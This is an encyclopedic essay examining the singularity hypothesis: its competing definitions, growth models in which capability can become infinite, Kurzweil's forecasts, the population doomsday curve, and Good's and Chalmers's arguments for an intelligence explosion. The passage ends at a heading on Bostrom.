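# The singularity hypothesis and the hope placed in it

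## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological progress, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), will at some point become so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. Most people who hold it picture a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research faster, and progress outpaces the people who started it. For most of its history the idea was confined to a few mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers, but it has since become part of company strategy. Leading AI firms now talk of letting a system do more and more of the work of building its successor, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes them as both hoping for and fearing the acceleration that could follow.

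Some people who expect a singularity look forward to it because they think machines far more intelligent than people could end scarcity or postpone death. Others fear it, and many economists and philosophers do not expect it at all. People disagree partly because "singularity" refers to at least three different ideas.

### Three ideas under one name

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an expression stops having an ordinary finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the term to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of one of the founders of computing. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was advancing faster and faster, as if towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" that would bring the familiar human way of life to an end. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, so the word may be his,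 although later writers credit it to von Neumann. The passage does not mention thinking machines.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the hypothesis in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was cautiously hopeful about this. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

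Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its best-known definition at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines it as a point at which we have to throw away our models because "a new reality rules". Vinge argues by analogy with animals, which solve new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. If other minds ran such experiments much faster than we do, we should expect to predict what they do about as well as animals predict what we do. Vinge lists four possible routes to such minds: AI, computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, and biologists improving the human brain. Without superhuman intellect, he thought, there would be no singularity, only a glut of technical riches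 that people never properly absorbed.

In Vinge's version, the singularity is a limit on knowledge, a horizon we cannot see past. He does not keep to this strictly, since later in the same essay he describes minds beyond it that copy and merge pieces of themselves and communicate far faster than speech. The defensible claim is probably that ordinary forecasting fails beyond the horizon, while a few general inferences still hold.

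Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the term to general readers in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He describes the singularity as the steep part of a curve that has been rising throughout the history of technology. In his account, progress compounds at a rate that itself slowly increases. He is willing to name years because he expects machines to become more intelligent than people when this trend reaches the necessary level.

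Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of self-improving AI, argued in 2007 that these versions contradict one another more than they support one another. Extending today's trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, as Kurzweil does, means denying that prediction fails there. A smooth curve also leaves little room for the sudden upswing that Good described. Yudkowsky seems to be right, because different evidence would refute each version. A long slowdown in technology would seriously weaken Kurzweil's version but not Good's, which needs only one machine that is good enough at designing machines. If research got harder as fast as the machines got better at it, Good's explosion would die out. Vinge's horizon could still exist, since a single mind far above ours might be enough to make the future unpredictable to us.

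### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but authors set the threshold differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It adds that the first system to reach this threshold will already be superhuman at many of those tasks.

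Superintelligence commonly means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to outperform any one person. We therefore learn little from a forecast of superintelligence by a given year unless the forecaster says which definition they mean.

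Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes it as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion, with a singularity as the supposed end state of that process. The paper also uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method and the gains taper off, and strong self-improvement, in which the system gets better at improving itself. It classes virtually all current self-improving systems as weak and says that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

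Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" much more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon run out. By his definition it has already begun, because AI systems write some of the code for new AI systems and have found faster ways to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of neural networks. It has not begun by the stricter definition of Zhang and colleagues. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether self-improvement is under way.

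### Six claims that come apart

Behind all the versions, and behind most of the hopes that people attach to them, stands a chain of claims that a reader can accept or reject one at a time:

1. Machines reach the research ability of human scientists and engineers.
2. They use that ability to improve their successors.
3. The improvement accelerates.
4. It goes very far before it levels off.
5. It transforms the economy and human life.
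6. The result is good for us.

Vinge described a world in which machines never reach human research ability. He took seriously the idea that single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design work that keeps hardware improving, and performance would level off. People would have very powerful computers and, in his view, something like a golden age, but progress would end.

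Continuing acceleration matters less than enthusiasts or critics tend to assume. Ord points out that AI could give its own research a one-time tenfold speedup, so that each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. He thinks this alone would bring many of the dangers that people associate with an intelligence explosion.

How far self-improvement would go is a separate question, and many of the grander hopes depend on the answer. A self-improving system might stall at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Genewein and colleagues take very rapid progress seriously, but they say that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or upload human brains.

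The economy could be transformed without the other developments the hypothesis predicts, and might not be transformed even if they occurred. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year as hardware and software become more efficient. If that trend continued for ten years, work costing a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", and it would change a great deal without an intelligence explosion, even if AI never became more capable than it is now. They also mention Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". On that view, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and might have them slowly enough for societies to adapt.

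The last claim is that the outcome will be good, and many people who accept the earlier claims do not accept this one. Vinge wrote that the kind of machine Good imagined would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was possible, and that other outcomes could be more frightening. Even the best case he described, in which people become their own successors and need not die, unsettled him. He argued that a mind living for thousands of years would have to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, and might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had been. He ended by doubting that our ideas of good and evil would fit such an era.

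Most arguments over the hypothesis address only one or two of these claims, and an objection to one can be right without weakening the others. Economists ask whether research gets harder faster than machines get better at it, which bears on acceleration, and whether slow inputs elsewhere would hold the economy back, which bears on transformation. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the acceleration could last. People who try to date the singularity are mostly estimating when machines will match human researchers. Scholars who compare the belief to a religion focus on the promised good outcome.

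The chain also costs something in probability. Take a person who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, provided that the ones before it hold. For that person the chance of the whole package is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times, or about 26 per cent. Someone can sincerely find every step likely and the happy ending unlikely. (The chance of a transformed economy is higher than this sum suggests, because cheap AI could bring it about with no acceleration at all.)

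### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

"Accelerating" is a vague word, and one equation does most of the work of making it precise:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how strongly present capability affects the speed of further improvement. If r is 0, capability has no effect on the speed. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, four times as fast. Every case in the table starts at A = 1, with k = 1 per year.

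| r | A after t years | After 6 months | After 0.9 years | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 11 |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | infinite | no value |

With r = 1, growth is exponential. The percentage rate is constant, each doubling takes about eight months, and A is finite at every date. With r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and the percentage rate rises in proportion to A. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (six months, then three months, then six weeks), so infinitely many doublings fit within one year. The date at which the equation gives an infinite value is a mathematical singularity.

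Any exponent r above 1 eventually produces a singularity. With these starting values, it comes after 1/(r − 1) years, so an exponent of 1.1 puts it ten years away. In practice, this growth is hard to distinguish from a plain exponential at first. After one year, the curve for r = 1.1 stands at 2.87 and the exponential at 2.72, a difference too small for any realistic measurement of AI capability to detect. After nine years, the first curve stands at ten billion and the exponential at about eight thousand.

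Ord shows that capability can grow faster than every exponential without becoming infinite at any date. This is impossible in the equation only because it uses powers of A. One alternative is to replace A^r with A log A, using the natural logarithm. A must then start above 1, because log 1 is zero and there would be no growth. If A starts at 2, capability reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and about 1.1 million after three. The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit and so eventually exceeds any fixed rate, but A remains finite at every date.

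The reason is how the waiting times add up. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, a small further rise dA takes dA/f(A) years. When f(A) is A², the waiting times from 1 to infinity add up to exactly one year. When f(A) is A log A, their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. This second case is still not reassuring, because A rises from 2 to more than 10¹⁰⁰ in under six years.

If improvement is continuous, such cases fall in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Ord's more important point is that AI research proceeds in rounds, each of which takes some time, which he calls the generation time. If a system adds the square of its capability in each round, which is the step-by-step version of r = 2, its capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth round. But only finitely many rounds fit before any given date,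 and each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite.

A singularity can come only if each round of improvement takes less time than the last, and the times shrink fast enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers that run on computers double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of real rounds can shrink towards zero like this. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster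 exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally flatten. This is theory, and nobody has yet observed a full cycle of the process.

How A grows also depends on what it measures. Over the same games, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating, and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A few measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes at that kind of task, even if it is no cleverer than a person at anything else.

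Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes intelligence itself will go to infinity. Those who use hyperbolic models claim that the curve fits for a while, possibly across an enormous range of capability, until something the equation leaves out takes over. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect frictions in any finite system to bend the curve into an S well before the critical date. They also note that people now commonly use "singularity" for the outcome of any rapid takeoff, including exponential ones, which contain no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil is an example. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Ord cites, he preferred the A log A form to powers above 1 because it avoids infinity, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

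## The argument from accelerating growth

Kurzweil's case for the singularity begins with graphs of past progress. He finds that technology has been speeding up for as long as anyone can measure it, and he projects that trend into the future. An older version of the argument does the same with world population. Growth did accelerate in both cases, so the dispute is about why it did and whether the cause will last.

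### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, because both use the products of one stage to build the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so each generation of tools shortens the work on the next. Kurzweil also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, which increases the growth rate itself.

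He argues that each technology follows an S-curve, in which improvement is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the method reaches its limits. A new method then takes over and the overall rise continues. His main example is computing, where he counts five methods since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and thought that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

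As evidence, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, puts this into equations. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and W grows in proportion to computing power, then dW/dt = cW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate g, the equation becomes dW/dt = ce^(gt)W, and the percentage growth rate of W itself grows exponentially. In this model, W grows faster than exponentially only because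 spending keeps growing. If spending levelled off, W would return to ordinary exponential growth.

The appendix also derives the same shape a second way, from the A log A growth that Kurzweil prefers because it never reaches infinity. He writes it as dW/dt = W + W log W, where the extra W changes only the constants, and says the data fit this curve. He justifies the logarithm by a network effect. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable, so he sets the value per user at the logarithm of the number of users. This is weak support, since a network's value to its users differs from the speed at which engineers learn. The record of the 49 machines is much better evidence than the theory.

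### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI combines a hardware forecast with a software forecast. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that reproducing what a human brain does takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and a $1,000 machine to reach it by 2020. He was nearly right about supercomputers, since Japan's K computer passed the mark in 2011.

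In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, so he thought it conservative to expect working models of all of them by the mid-2020s. With the hardware and software both in place, he predicted, computers would by the end of the 2020s pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text has to tell a machine from a person.

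The date of 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which rests almost entirely on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), written by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
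3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶, so one year's production matches the whole human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶, and one year's production is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
5. The change in the early 2030s is not yet profound enough to count as a singularity, but the billionfold change is.

The last step is a judgement, and AI Impacts could find no clear reason for it. If machines as capable as the whole human race were built every year in the 2030s, that would seem disruptive enough. A billionfold might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something drastic should already have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil expects software to improve fast but gives no timeline for its progress, so nobody can check whether it would keep up with the hardware.

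The hardware forecast requires very fast growth. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about fifteen years, computing power per dollar has to double thirty times, or once every six months. Even the formula in Kurzweil's appendix gives slower growth, reaching 10²⁶ in 2049.

### What changed in the 2024 book

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045. He also keeps his 2029 date for human-level AI, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, which reports on his Guardian interview. He repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and that no rate of change will become infinite.

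Kurzweil has changed his explanation of progress in AI more than his predicted dates. In 2005 he expected engineers to learn the methods of intelligence mainly from the brain. In 2024 he credited the recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and very large amounts of data. Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as he predicts, much of his earlier reasoning about the software will have been wrong.

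He also now describes the long-run growth of computing per dollar as ordinary exponential growth, a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He says a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book came out. Over the 18 years to 2023, that is one doubling every 16 months, which is very fast for any technology. But the formula in the book's appendix implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, some twenty times more. The comparison is rough because the two series do not count exactly the same machines, but it suggests that the growth rate has stopped rising.

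If each doubling takes 16 months, the thirty doublings between the early 2030s and the singularity would take forty years, which would move the singularity, as Kurzweil defines it, from 2045 to the 2070s. The slower pace matters much less for his 2029 prediction, because the firms that build the most capable AI spend billions of dollars on computers and are not limited by what $1,000 will buy.

### Hand-picked milestones and S-curves without successors

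Kurzweil thinks his law holds far beyond computing, and supports this with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The chart plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. An obvious objection is that he chose the milestones. He replies that the same line appears when he combines fifteen lists from other sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. It also appears in the work of the physicist Theodore Modis, who merged such lists into 28 clusters of events.

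More lists do not remove the problem, because their compilers all lived at about the same time. People tend to divide recent history more finely than the distant past, and that habit alone would produce the line. Kurzweil, for example, counts two billion years from the origin of life to complex cells, and 14 years from the personal computer to the Web. Life began roughly four billion years before he drew his chart in 2005, and the personal computer appeared roughly thirty years before, so each gap is about half of the time that remained until then. Gaps that keep halving like this run out in 2005, and nobody thinks the singularity happened that year. Someone who drew up a list in 1900 would probably have found a similar line ending in 1900.

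Modis drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his clusters. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted the milestones with both an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. He judged the logistic curve the better choice, and on that curve the pace of change has already peaked. The lower part of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so it is hard to distinguish the two using data from before the bend. Modis's peak and Kurzweil's acceleration also depend on the same subjective milestones, so it is hard to put much trust in either.

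The computing data are far harder to dismiss. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit his curves. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* by asking whether Lanier really imagined that a calculating device from about 1901 gave better value than the devices of 2001. This is a good answer about the direction of the trend, which no choice of machines could reverse, but the exact shape of the curve depends more on which machines are chosen.

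Kurzweil also had to choose which technologies to plot. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that he does not mention the many technologies that have broken the law. Passenger aircraft, for example, got faster for decades, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde did, but too few passengers would pay for the extra speed. Astronauts first walked on the Moon in 1969, and nobody has landed there since 1972. When a technology's S-curve flattens, growth continues only if physics allows a successor and somebody will fund it. Computing has had such successors for more than a century.

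Kurzweil accepts that rabbits in a new habitat eventually run out of food. He thinks technology is different because its growth depends on better tools and human ingenuity, neither of which is close to running out, and he does not expect computing to reach the limits set by matter and energy this century. That would leave room for a successor to the silicon chip, but it does not guarantee that one will arrive on time. In 2001 he expected the switch by 2019, and in 2024 he still described it as yet to come. Chipmakers now stack some circuits in layers, but most of the gain since 2001 has come from improving the fifth method. Computing still became much cheaper, which supports his forecasts, but his theory that new methods replace old ones has been largely untested since the 1960s.

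### A population heading for infinity

The older evidence is that the human population grew faster as it became larger. In *Doomsday* (1960), Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, set out to explain why. Most biological models assume that crowding slows growth, since animals compete for food and attract predators. The three researchers thought humans might differ because communication lets them cooperate against nature. A larger population might then be better at keeping its members alive, and so might grow faster.

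They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N, and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent r of 2.01, almost exactly the case in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, now only weeks away, although the authors gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Past estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. By the authors' reckoning, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

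The table compares the equation with United Nations estimates of the actual population, rounded. The last column gives the growth rate the equation required in each year.

| Year | Equation | Actual population | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% a year |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% a year |
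| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% a year |

For early October 2026 the equation gives more than 1.5 trillion people, against about 8.3 billion alive.

*End of the world in 2026?* plots the curve against newer data and dates its failure to around 2000. But the equation requires the growth rate to keep rising, and that stopped much earlier. World population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. The population was already above the curve in 1960 and grew faster than the equation required for some years after that, so it stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. Someone who compared only the totals in 1990 would have thought the equation still worked, more than twenty years after growth had begun to slow.

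### Why growth sped up, and what broke the loop

The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). As Ord summarizes it, Kremer found that over the last million years the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive. In his explanation, a larger population has more inventors, and a new idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. For most of history, better technology also meant more surviving children, with little lasting gain in income per person, so new ideas increased the population, and the larger population then produced more ideas.

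Kremer found some support in a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from Eurasia and Africa. By about 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, and Tasmania, the smallest, ranked last in both. This fits his account, but the comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in their crops and animals.

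In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson instead described long-run growth as a series of steady exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, with each mode growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern repeated, a fourth mode might appear within a century and double the world economy in a matter of days. Hanson said that the data only weakly support this. His caution is justified, because the pattern contains just two transitions and does not explain what would cause a third. Kremer, unlike Hanson, proposes a mechanism, but both rely on figures for prehistoric populations and output that are largely guesswork.

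Kremer's loop broke when rising prosperity stopped speeding up population growth. As countries grew richer, more children survived, women gained schooling and paid work, contraception spread, and parents chose smaller families. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has a little over two today. Economic growth raised incomes but no longer produced a matching rise in the number of potential inventors. Families shrank first in countries where food was plentiful, which fits poorly with the claim in *End of the world in 2026?* that the forecast failed because it neglected limited resources. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended families of just over two children and mentioned heavy taxes as one way to achieve this. Most countries have reached that level or fallen below it without such taxes.

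People who expect a singularity reply that AI could repair the broken link. Ord sets out the argument with a standard equation from growth economics:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. β is above zero and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If L stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than an exponential, because the exponent on A is below 1. In this model, the steady technological growth of modern times depended on a growing population.

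Now suppose that AI systems do the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. If A stands for that efficiency, L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better technology now directly supplies more researchers. Growth is hyperbolic if λ exceeds β, even with a fixed stock of chips. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the power of A is 1.3 and growth is hyperbolic. If β is 1, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. A firm could also spend its profits on more chips, which would turn output into researchers without relying on people to have children or waiting twenty years for those children to grow up.

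Ord points out that A measures efficiency in this model, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour and leaves out any gain in intelligence. For that reason, he treats it as something like a lower bound. The lower bound still assumes that AI can do all of a researcher's job, and the equation alone cannot show that λ exceeds β. The population record is good evidence that a feedback loop between ideas and inventors once accelerated growth for thousands of years. It also shows the risk of extending the curve, since nothing in the two thousand years of data used by von Foerster and colleagues indicated that growth would slow because parents had fewer children.

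## The argument from machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from what a sufficiently capable machine could do rather than from a historical curve, so it would still stand even if every trend that Kurzweil plotted flattened out. But it depends on several assumptions about machines that nobody has built. Academics largely ignored the argument for decades, and the careful statements of those assumptions are fairly recent.

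### Good's argument in steps

Good made the argument in three sentences. Written out, it has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
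5. Machine intelligence therefore explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good left the fourth step implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning for it in *The Singularity* (2010). People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can be no better than the best machine people can design. A machine that designs better than people do could exceed that limit, and so could produce a machine better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

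This shows only that each machine can improve on the last by some amount. If the improvements shrank fast enough, the series could go on for ever and the improvements would still add up to very little.

Another objection is that Good's machine outperforms any individual, but thousands of specialists work together to design a modern computer. A machine that beat each of them separately might still do worse than the whole group. The obvious reply is that software can be copied, so a firm with enough chips could run thousands of these machines at once. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff was already discussing a population explosion of artificial researchers in 1985.

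Good spent most of his paper on how an ultraintelligent machine might work. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. He also thought that a machine of ordinary human intellect could probably be made ultraintelligent for about twice the cost. On that estimate, matching people and far surpassing them are nearly the same achievement. Chalmers treats them as separate steps, each of which needs its own defence.

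### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
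3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is far more modest than Good's forecast or Kurzweil's. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

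Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could each be a defeater. Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because the conclusion would be trivially true if every possible cause of failure counted as a defeater.

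He gives two arguments that human-level AI can be built. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would give them a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no conventional computer program could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that they may be right, but that his argument doesn't require AI to be a conventional program. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since machines that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The objection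 he takes most seriously is that something nonphysical might help to control human behaviour and might be impossible to reproduce. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled. Both of his arguments support the possibility of human-level AI much better than they support any particular timescale for it.

His argument for the step to AI+ relies on an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not give people more intelligent children. Machine learning seems extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

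Chalmers's first argument for human-level AI relies on brain simulation, which does not by itself lead beyond human level. Once a simulation is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. He answers that simulated brains on fast hardware would help people find a method that does go further. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption. The difficulty matters less if human-level AI comes from machine learning, the route AI firms have taken.

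### Whether the gains keep their size

The step from AI+ to superintelligence is Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a sequence of machines, each created by the one before and each more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed ratio. Enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. To keep the sequence going, Chalmers assumes that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. He calls this the proportionality thesis.

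If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and every later machine improves on its own creator by 10 per cent, the 49th machine will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine's creator. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail if the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain would then level off at about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

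The gains shrink more slowly in a sequence between these cases: 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on. Intelligence has no ceiling in this sequence, but it would need more than 10¹⁹ generations to rise a hundredfold. A critic of the argument therefore needs to show only that the gains shrink at this moderate pace, not that intelligence has an upper limit.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the very start of computing. Chalmers's better defence is that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence,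 rather than for every possible system or all the way to infinity.

All of this assumes that "10 per cent more intelligent" means something. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It requires an ability, perhaps programming, that lets systems with more of it create systems with proportionately more still. That ability must also bring with it others that people care about, such as the ability to do science.

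This is probably the more useful version, because programming ability is easier to test than general intelligence. It also shows how the explosion could disappoint, since programming ability might grow explosively while other abilities barely improved. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that science would keep up with programming than that happiness would, although better designers might be better at creating happy systems.

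He thinks the most likely obstacles to a singularity are motivational. People may decide not to build such machines, or AI+ may decide not to build its successors. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to stop the research because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because stopping would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

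### Solomonoff's shrinking intervals

Chalmers's sequence of machines has no timetable. If each of the 49 generations took two years, the hundredfold rise would take almost a century. To conclude that it would happen "soon after", he also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Solomonoff's example of AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of their own computers shows how much difference speed could make. It comes from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which also dates a series of milestones on the way to machines well beyond a single human. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the time needed for n doublings is

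2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 4/2ⁿ years

Three doublings take 3.5 years and ten take 3.996. However many more follow, the total never passes four years.

This is an explosion of speed, and the researchers need not become any cleverer. Chalmers combines it with an explosion of intelligence by supposing that each machine is both twice as fast as its creator and 10 per cent more intelligent. All 49 generations then fit into the same four years. Taken literally, this means the last machine would have to design and build its successor in less than a millionth of a second. That is absurd, and Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process long before it reached infinity.

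But the conclusion holds without the absurd part. If speed stopped rising after ten doublings, each later generation would take about 17 hours, and the remaining 39 would take four weeks in total. The hundredfold rise would still come in little more than four years. The real difficulty is that, while a program can perhaps rewrite itself in 17 hours, nobody can design, manufacture and install a new processor that quickly, however fast the designers think.

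As Ord recounts, Moravec found that a much weaker improvement than halving the interval each time is enough for a singularity. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the intervals are 2 years, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the intervals are 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

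### Bostrom's ratio of effort to difficulty

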